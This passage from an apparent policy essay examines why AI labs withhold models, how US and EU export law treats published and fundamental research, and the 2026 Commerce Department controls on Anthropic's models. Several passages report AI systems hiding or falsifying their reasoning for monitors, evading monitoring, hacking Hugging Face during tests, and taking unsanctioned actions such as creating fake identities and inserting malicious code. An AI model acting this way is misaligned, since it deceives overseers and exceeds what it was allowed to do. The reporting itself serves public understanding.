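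The commercial evidence is mixed. Anthropic temporarily gave up general sales, committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It also gave early access to eleven large partners, including Amazon and Google, both major investors in Anthropic, and planned to charge partners once the credits ran out. It gave more than 40 other organizations access so they could secure critical software. The software developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, wrote that calling a model too dangerous "is a great way to build buzz" but that he expected the caution to be warranted this time.

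OpenAI was also preparing a limited release, planning to offer a similar model to a small set of companies through its "Trusted Access for Cyber" programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic later offered newer versions under the names Mythos and Fable, which the US government briefly forced offline in June. By September it was updating both in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and excessive refusals, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. Anthropic thus moved from refusing release in April to controlled sales within a few months. This roughly matched its promise to widen access to models of this class once it had tested its safeguards on a less risky one.

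### Models that may never leave the building

By November the argument had moved from delaying models to never releasing them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. These people said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

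The sources are anonymous and the test results are private, so the report is good evidence of what employees fear but weaker evidence of what the models can do. The employees don't appear to be repeating their companies' official position, since some told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

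A company can profit from a model it never releases. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which its staff were using "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anthropic did not claim that Model 2 was too dangerous to release and described it as one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. But the example shows that if a company kept a model for internal use only, the public and competitors would go without it while the company had a better tool for building its next product. Mills also describes a proposal under which companies would sell products in science, mathematics and business that draw on models nobody else can use directly.

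### Is safety a pretext?

Some people suspect that safety is a pretext because laboratories benefit from withholding. It keeps rivals from copying their work and lets them advertise how powerful that work is. The usual reply is that withholding also costs them revenue, and Anthropic did give up sales when it restricted Mythos. But this reply applies only when a laboratory turns customers away. A company that sells access to a hosted model loses no revenue by keeping the weights and training methods secret, because it never meant to give them away.

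The suspicion grows because outsiders usually cannot check the danger themselves. Crootof called this "the pretext problem" in 2019. She answered that researchers can keep a system private but disclose what it does and why they are withholding it, and that others can then publicly criticize reasons that don't "pass the laugh test." This worked reasonably well for GPT-2, whose samples anyone could read, and for Mythos, whose discoveries other programmers could inspect. It does not work for internal models when the companies publish neither the models nor the tests.

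Sceptics also point out that the harms feared from GPT-2 never arrived. Some later dangers, however, have been real. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during testing in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. These incidents refute the idea that the companies invented the danger, but they are weaker support for withholding, because they happened before or outside any public release of the models' weights. They do support a suggestion by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, to move away from public release as the main point at which safety is checked, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights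 AI power struggle* (2026).

The last step in the argument, from a commercial motive to a false danger, does not follow. A company can want to protect its lead and also be right that its model would help attackers. But the motive does affect how much anyone should rely on the company's word. Anthropic's motive matters fairly little in the case of Mythos because the flaws were visible. OpenAI offered hardly anything except its word when it withheld GPT-4's training methods, so its competitive motive is a good reason to discount the safety claim.

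### Telling the motives apart

Some behaviour is consistent with both safety and competitive motives. A laboratory that releases a model once a rival has matched it may have concluded that withholding no longer protects anyone, or that it no longer has an advantage to protect. Evidence is more useful in cases where the two motives would lead a laboratory to act differently.

| What to examine | If danger drives the decision | If advantage drives it |
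|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | People who can fix the problem, including those who cannot pay | Large customers, investors and allies |
| What stays secret | The dangerous ability, with test results published | Whatever would help a rival or embarrass the company |
| Use inside the company | Tighter controls there too, if the model itself may misbehave | Business as usual |
| Conditions for release | Stated in advance and tied to safeguards | Vague, or revised as the market changes |
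| Money | The company gives up sales it could have made | Sales continue by another route |

Project Glasswing has features of both columns. Its free credits and open-source donations look like an attempt to fix the problem, but its partners look much like the customers Anthropic would most want. The paper that DeepMind allegedly blocked belongs in the right column, because publishing a comparison of two models' safety would not have helped anyone cause harm.

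Internal records would be better evidence than any of this, particularly if they showed what a company's leaders said about danger before they knew how a decision would affect sales. Such records rarely become public. The Musk trial released some, including Brockman's personal journal, but the jury decided the case on the question of dates and never had to weigh them.

### Releasing under pressure

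Commercial pressure can also lead a laboratory to release something it should have withheld. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, said companies keep building AI systems because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, even though researchers still have no reliable way to align those systems. He added that more senior employees were more worried (Fortune, 2026).

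OpenAI's clause allowing it to relax safeguards after a rival's release drew a similar complaint when the company published it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." Refusing can also hurt a company. After Anthropic turned down US Defense Department terms on safety grounds in early 2026, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). That dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not whether to release one, but other laboratories will have noticed what happened to Anthropic.

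OpenAI's handling of Astra is harder to judge. About a week after OpenAI warned of the model's hacking ability in August 2026, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. On September 3, less than four weeks after its warning, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The model was also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

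Four weeks may have been enough. OpenAI had tightened its security, and restricting one set of abilities while selling the rest is sensible if the restriction holds. But events would have looked the same if the company had chosen a launch date first and then found safeguards to fit it. OpenAI's board has a safety committee that can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that the committee's requests for more data did delay models and that nobody pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that doubts how independently OpenAI's nonprofit oversees the company, welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened.

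## How export law exempts published and fundamental research

A laboratory that governs itself can publish or withhold almost anything, but under US export law the government can object, because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides what needs a licence to go abroad. Oddly, because the law exempts published and fundamental research, posting an AI model's weights online usually removes them from export control, while keeping them secret leaves them subject to it.

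### Where the exemption came from

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was using American science to build better weapons, and some wanted tighter limits on what scientists could share. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academies study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The result, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report.

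Corson's panel found that a lot of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that very little of it had come from universities or open publication. It recommended leaving university research alone unless the technology met four conditions at once:

1. It was developing rapidly, with a short gap between the basic science and its use.
2. It had direct military applications, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
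3. Its transfer would give the Soviets a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

A leading AI model plausibly meets the first three, with China in place of the Soviet Union. The fourth is harder to meet, because Chinese laboratories publish models that are not far behind the best American ones. By the panel's reasoning, restricting an American model makes sense only while the American lead lasts.

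The panel also expected a small grey area of projects that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification. A funding agency might get 60 days to read a manuscript and ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel did not want officials to use export rules in these cases, because it found the rules vague and hard to understand. The government's list of militarily critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was classified, so some people who had to follow the list could not read all of it.

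Three years later, President Reagan adopted a simpler policy in National Security Decision Directive 189, which the White House published as *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development and production. The products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work. This removed the grey area, because an official who wanted to stop a paper had to formally classify it, and researchers could otherwise publish.

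The directive covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it doesn't protect research that a company funds itself. It also forbids other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so it still allows export controls, which rest on a statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and the memorandum circulated with it contained a loophole for the administration.

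The directive still stands in 2026. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in guidance released in August 2025, according to COGR (2025), an association of research universities. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still uses the 1985 definition when it reviews grant proposals (Department of War, 2026).

However, Congress and the agencies have attached many conditions to funding. The department may not fund a university to do fundamental research with an organisation on any of 13 government lists. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats*, a summary by the Association of American Universities, describes further rules on security training, disclosure of foreign money and participation in foreign talent programmes. These conditions mostly restrict who can take part in research and who can pay for it, and leave researchers free to publish the results. More may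 follow, since a White House strategy called for new approaches to safeguarding research (Graham 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

### When material counts as published

Export law has similar protections, and they also apply to companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out which items the rules cover. The regulations impose no obligations for items outside that scope, and whether an item within it needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going and who will use it.

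Section 734.7 contains the published exclusion, the rule that most public information and software falls outside the regulations. The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, applies to unclassified material that someone has "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination." It gives five examples:

- subscriptions open to anyone
- public libraries
- open conferences
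- unlimited distribution in any form, including on a public website
- submission to journal editors, reviewers, conference organisers or fellow researchers, if the author intends the material to become public once accepted

The last example lets a scientist send a draft to a reviewer in another country before it appears. It explicitly includes datasets and algorithms.

The exclusion covers software and "technology", which in export law means the technical information needed to develop, produce or use something. Weights probably qualify as technology, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 directive to Anthropic. If so, a developer that posts weights for anyone to download and pass on has published them, and the regulations no longer cover them. The section does not require the developer to ask permission first or show that the release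 is safe.

The Corson panel gave a good reason for an exemption like this. Information available inside the United States is, in practice, also available abroad, so a licence requirement achieves nothing. The same reasoning applies to model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. But it only justifies leaving public material uncontrolled, and doesn't address whether the developer should have published it. That distinction usually matters little for a scientific paper, but the decision to publish is the most important one for the weights of a dangerous model.

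Many developers release weights under licences that limit what people can do with the model, or make users accept terms before downloading it. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers these weights. A ban on military use probably does not affect the exclusion, because it restricts use rather than dissemination. A licence that forbids passing the weights to certain people looks more like a restriction on "further dissemination", even though the weights are easy to download.

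The *Harvard Law Review* essay also suggests that the exclusion gives Anthropic "a plausible out" for Fable 5, which Anthropic offered only as a hosted model. That seems doubtful for the weights, because no customer received them. The essay's stronger argument is that a customer who sends a question and gets an answer has not received the model's technology.

### When research counts as fundamental

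Researchers also need protection before they publish, because export law treats some conversations as exports. If an American laboratory gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in the United States who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Without an exemption, a professor might need a licence to show controlled code to an Iranian doctoral student.

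Section 734.8 contains the exclusion for fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security adopted its present wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). To qualify, research must be in science, engineering or mathematics and of a kind whose results people ordinarily publish. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. They must also intend to publish the material, which means they must be free to do so without restriction. They do not have to work at a university.

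A sponsor can still read a draft to check that the authors have not accidentally revealed proprietary information it gave them, and it may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If it can veto the findings themselves, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and they lose the exclusion until the sponsor lifts the restriction. If a government agency funds the research and has reserved the right to refuse publication, the results qualify only after the researchers have satisfied its controls and are free to publish. A general reminder in a contract that export laws exist, or that the government could classify the work, does not count as such a control.

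The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends a university team controlled software for a project, that software stays controlled. The exclusion applies only to information, so a team still needs any required licence to ship a controlled machine abroad.

Researchers lose the exclusion for any result they choose to hold as "restricted or proprietary". The regulations then apply to that result if it is of a kind they otherwise cover. The same file of weights can therefore move in or out of export law, depending largely on whether the researchers choose to restrict it.

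If a team planned to publish a model but then withholds the weights because they look dangerous, the weights come under export law. That is reasonable, since somebody should control them, but it awkwardly leaves the cautious team with export rules that a careless team avoids by publishing a similar model.

Researchers and their universities apply these tests themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security is the only agency that can determine what its regulations cover, and it will advise people on licences. Yet under its rules, nobody may rely on that advice as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a nervous university might restrict research that the law exempts.

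### One model in three settings

Suppose a university team that includes a doctoral student from abroad trains a language model, producing a paper, code and a set of weights. Whether these are exempt depends on what the team has promised and what it plans to release.

| Setting | Paper | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university plans to publish everything | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| A sponsor must approve publication | Not exempt until the sponsor approves | Not exempt until the sponsor approves | Not exempt until the sponsor approves |
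| A company keeps the model as a trade secret | Exempt if the company publishes it | Not exempt | Not exempt |

In the first setting, the foreign student can work on everything from the beginning, because the team is free to publish and intends to. If the team decides to publish only the paper, the paper stays exempt, but the code and weights do not.

In the second setting, a company pays for the project under a contract that gives it approval over publications. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a guide for the university's own researchers, treats such a clause as ending the exclusion. A ban on foreign participants also ends it, as does a private confidentiality agreement between the professor and the sponsor, even if the main contract does not mention it. The university would then have to work out whether the student needs a licence to see the code and weights.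 If the sponsor approves only the paper for publication, only the paper becomes exempt. If the contract only let the sponsor check for its own secrets, everything would be exempt, as in the first setting.

In the third setting, a company trains the same model to sell access to it. Its scientists can publish a paper about the model, which exempts the paper but not the weights, however detailed the paper is. If the company later posts the weights for anyone to copy, they become exempt too.

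An item that is "not exempt" may still not need a licence. Items on no control list can go to most countries without one, and no list entry now covers weights as such. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not published weights. Commerce rescinded it that May. A company that keeps its weights secret therefore has a smaller burden than the table might suggest, though future rules could still control those weights.

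### How the government can narrow the exemption

The exclusion for published material is a regulation, and Commerce has already made two exceptions to it. One is for encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapon because it could keep an enemy's messages secret. Publishing such software does not automatically exempt it. Under Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the regulations, but the same code on a disk is, unless it meets further conditions.

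Those conditions, in section 742.15(b), are now easy to meet. Most people who post encryption source code publicly don't have to do anything more. Anyone whose code uses non-standard cryptography must email the government a copy or its web address. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued over an earlier, much stricter version of these rules because he wanted to publish his encryption code.

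The second exception, in section 734.7(c), covers files for making guns. A file posted online stays controlled if it is ready to go into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool and the machine could use it to produce a firearm or a firearm's frame or receiver. Commerce wrote this exception in January 2020, when it was about to take over regulation of many firearms from the State Department, whose rules were stricter. A court blocked the transfer of the gun files that March. Commerce took them over only after an appeals court vacated the injunction, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021).

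Commerce could try to write a similar exception for the weights of certain models. The firearms rule is a better starting point than the encryption rule because it depends on what the file does. A file that a machine can turn directly into a gun stays controlled, while a gunsmithing textbook is exempt. An AI exception could likewise cover weights that are ready to run but not the paper about them. Commerce would still need a way to decide which models are dangerous enough, and the firearms rule doesn't help with that because people already know what a gun does.

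Such a rule could deter American developers from posting weights and would let the government punish those that did, but it could not recover copies already downloaded.

### The Dutch licence for a flu paper

The American definition covers applied as well as basic research, so research with a practical aim can qualify. The European Union's export rules exempt only "basic scientific research", defined as work to gain new knowledge that is not primarily directed at a practical aim. That definition caused difficulty for the virologist Ron Fouchier in 2012.

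Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. While a US biosecurity board debated whether the work should be published in full, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. He argued that the research was basic, although it also had practical benefits for vaccines and for monitoring the virus. A Dutch official replied that a detailed analysis of the legislation had shown that the exemption for basic research did not apply. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, quoted him in *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* as saying, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript".

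He applied under protest and received the licence on April 27, 2012. He had faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Erasmus then went to court, arguing that he had never needed a licence. It said that the research was basic and that his methods were already well known, so the work should also have qualified for a separate exemption for public information. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research.

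An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in July 2015 because Fouchier had already applied for a licence and received it, which left nothing to decide. The court did not rule on his argument about basic research. Applying had lost him the chance to contest the requirement, though he would have risked prison if he had refused. No higher court settled what "basic" meant, and the EU kept the same exemption when it replaced its export regulation in 2021.

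Fouchier and the government both had a reasonable case. He wanted to answer a basic question, what lets a flu virus spread between mammals, and he answered it by making a virus that did. Much AI research is also both basic and practical. A team that wants to learn whether a model can find security flaws may have to train one that finds them. Under the district court's reasoning, most work on new AI models would have a practical goal and fall outside the exemption.

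Under the American definition, Fouchier's aim would have mattered less than whether scientists ordinarily publish such results and whether he had accepted restrictions. That test favours the researcher and is easier to apply. However, Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* compares the Dutch and American handling of the case and finds the basic research exemption contentious in both systems.

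### Research and open models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates the sale and use of AI within the European Union, not exports, but it also affects how much freedom researchers and open developers have. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company building a commercial model can therefore claim this second exemption until it releases the model.

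Open-source developers get a narrower exemption. The developer of a general-purpose model can skip some technical documentation if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A developer that charges for the model is not supposed to get the exemption. The American exclusion for published information has no such condition and covers even information that people have to buy.

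The developer of an open model loses its exemption from that documentation if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), although the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

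This is a more sensible rule for weights than the American exclusion, because a developer that publishes a powerful model must still consider what it could do. The threshold is based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger, but anyone with the training figures can apply it. The Act does not ban releasing such a model, though the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A recall would accomplish little once people had downloaded the weights.

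### Vagueness, capture and verifiability

The exclusion for published material is fairly precise. Lawyers would nearly always agree that a model anyone can download, copy and share counts as published. They might disagree more often about fundamental research, because that exclusion depends on what people in a field "ordinarily" publish, and AI companies have begun to publish less, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If enough companies keep their training methods secret, an official could argue that research on such methods is no longer fundamental, even at a university that publishes everything.

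Both exclusions are relatively clear, partly because neither depends on how dangerous the material is, which is the hardest question. Unless the government has classified the work or written a special exception, the law treats a harmless model and a very dangerous one the same when their developers publish them.

Since the developer decides whether to publish, it can use publication to escape export controls. A company that would lose foreign customers to a licence requirement could publish its model's weights instead. This would ruin a company that depends on selling access to its model, but one that earns its money from chips or cloud services would lose much less.

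The government can misuse the exemption too. Unlike most agencies, Commerce does not have to invite public comment before it changes these rules, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It could write an exception to the exemption whose terms fit only the models of a company the administration disliked, with little warning to the company.

Outsiders can easily check whether a model's weights are public, but it is much harder to check whether a project counted as fundamental research, because that requires seeing its contracts and any side agreements. Even the university may not know about a professor's private promise to a sponsor. A team that relies on the exclusion does not have to file anything with the government, so the first outside check may be an investigation.

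## How export controls were applied to AI models in 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department has used export law on AI models in two ways. In January 2025 it issued a public rule with a numerical threshold, which the next administration dropped before any company had to comply. In June 2026 it sent a private letter to Anthropic, which took its two most powerful models offline within hours. Both measures applied to closed models, which their owners can still switch off.

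### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. The rule mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also added an entry to the control list, category 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. A company needed a licence to send such weights to anyone in any country unless an exception applied.

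Officials worried that better models would help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They chose to control model weights because a thief can copy the file and send it anywhere instantly. They saw some risk of theft even when the recipient was a trustworthy company in an allied country. They did not restrict remote use, so foreigners could have kept using American models through apps and APIs.

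The licence requirement had generous exceptions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), companies based in the United States or certain allied countries could deploy controlled weights abroad without a licence, except in countries under an arms embargo. Open-weight models were exempt, as was any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if it was above the threshold.

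The bureau said the exemption for open weights was consistent with its general practice and cited a 2024 report by another Commerce agency. In the rule, it also judged that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the exemption. The word "currently" left room for a later administration to decide otherwise.

The exemption could make it legally easier to publish a model's weights than to share them privately. Suppose an American company had trained a closed model above the threshold and wanted to give the weights to a hospital group in Brazil, which would keep them on guarded servers. The company would probably have needed a licence, because Brazil was not among the 18 close partners on the bureau's list. But it could have posted the same weights online without one, and anyone could then have downloaded them, including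 the foreign militaries that officials were trying to keep them from.

This matters less if companies only publish models that lag behind the frontier, since an adversary then gains little from downloading them. But the rule would not have stopped a company from publishing a frontier model. Each more capable open release would also have reduced the range of closed models under control, so a Chinese laboratory could have freed American closed models from control by publishing a better open model. That is consistent with judging a model by the risk it adds to what is already available, but it lets the least cautious developer set the threshold for everyone.

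Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework. Two days before that, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). Commerce promised a formal notice and a replacement. More than a year later, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy, so Commerce may not have formally repealed it. In practice, American export law had no specific control on AI models when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

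### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump responded to the new models' hacking abilities by signing Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a two-part review process.

The first part is a classified set of tests that measure a model's cyber capabilities. Officials use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides whether a model is covered.

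The second part is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. Because this release is limited to partners, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days. A critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* said an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

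The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis at Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without a statute. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model, and that the review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. For ten days, developers appeared to be free to decline.

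### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it now needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to give any foreign person access to them. This was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without a public rule.

Commerce had regularly used such letters to stop chip and equipment sales to particular Chinese customers, often as a first step towards a public restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The June letter was far broader, applying to every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic responded by shutting both models down worldwide.

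Anthropic and the administration agreed that someone had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the administration's. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated the weakness, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. In his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and sent the letter as a last resort after the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

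Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it probe Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None of them had found a universal method of defeating the safeguards, though Anthropic expected somebody eventually would. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

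Both accounts could be partly right. A test that finds only minor flaws may still reveal a method that would find worse ones, and outsiders cannot rule this out. But Anthropic's best argument was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on sale, could find the same flaws without any trick. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to protect against that particular danger. The government could have answered by showing that the method worked on harder targets, but it published no such evidence.

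### The models come back

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on June 26. He removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick had decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, but it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day, as Conner recounts in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

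OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter, but at the government's request it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "Bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the government now effectively licenses frontier models, because OpenAI received the request just after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

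The think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but Kessler largely supported its argument in testimony to a House committee in July. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next laboratory cooperate. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A company can still refuse a voluntary review, but it may then get a letter like Anthropic's.

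### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's first letter cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for cutting off a customer in Canada. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to the worry about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for applying such a licence requirement to every foreign person regardless of country.

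A more basic difficulty is that someone who uses a hosted model may not have received any technology. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might try to control, and the legal case weakens as the control gets broader.

| What the government controls | Who is affected | How well export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who work with them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Well, because the weights are the technology itself |
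| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for certain kinds of help | Arguably, if an answer contains information needed to develop or use an item the law already covers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, because users never receive the model |

Controlling the weights would have affected almost none of Anthropic's customers, but it would have barred some of the company's foreign researchers from the models. Rozenshtein notes that those researchers might have been the people who could fix the problem. Controlling dangerous answers would have matched the government's concern more closely, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

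The Commerce Department's earlier statements count against the broadest control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that using software in the cloud was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

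The government could reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability by distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs. Yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, so it would be strange to treat a conversation with a model more strictly.

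The House of Representatives also passed a bill in January 2026 to give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that many members thought Commerce lacked it. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. Overall, Commerce seems to have a strong legal case for controlling weights but a weak one for cutting off every foreign user.

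### One official's decision, and a customer's lawsuit

The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications. Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval and that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review. He said the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in Commerce. It is hard to see why blocking a model's export worldwide should need fewer approvals than allowing a single shipment of chips.

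The emergency is the best reason for the difference. If a model lets attackers break into hospitals, four departments should not spend a month discussing it. But an emergency only justifies acting first and reviewing soon afterwards. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that applied equally to everyone. Some Republicans also asked whether the bureau had the right priorities. Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security.

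Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated, but one of its customers sued the government. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the directive. It said the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on the model. Legion argued mainly that the directive exceeded the powers Congress had granted.

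No court appears to have ruled on the suit. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion filed it, so the company already has most of what it asked the judge to order. The case could end as Ron Fouchier's did in the Netherlands, with a court finding that no dispute remains. If so, Commerce could use the same letter again without having established that it is lawful. An appeal would be little help to the company that received it, because appeals take months and the order does its damage within days.

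### A review process that outsiders cannot read

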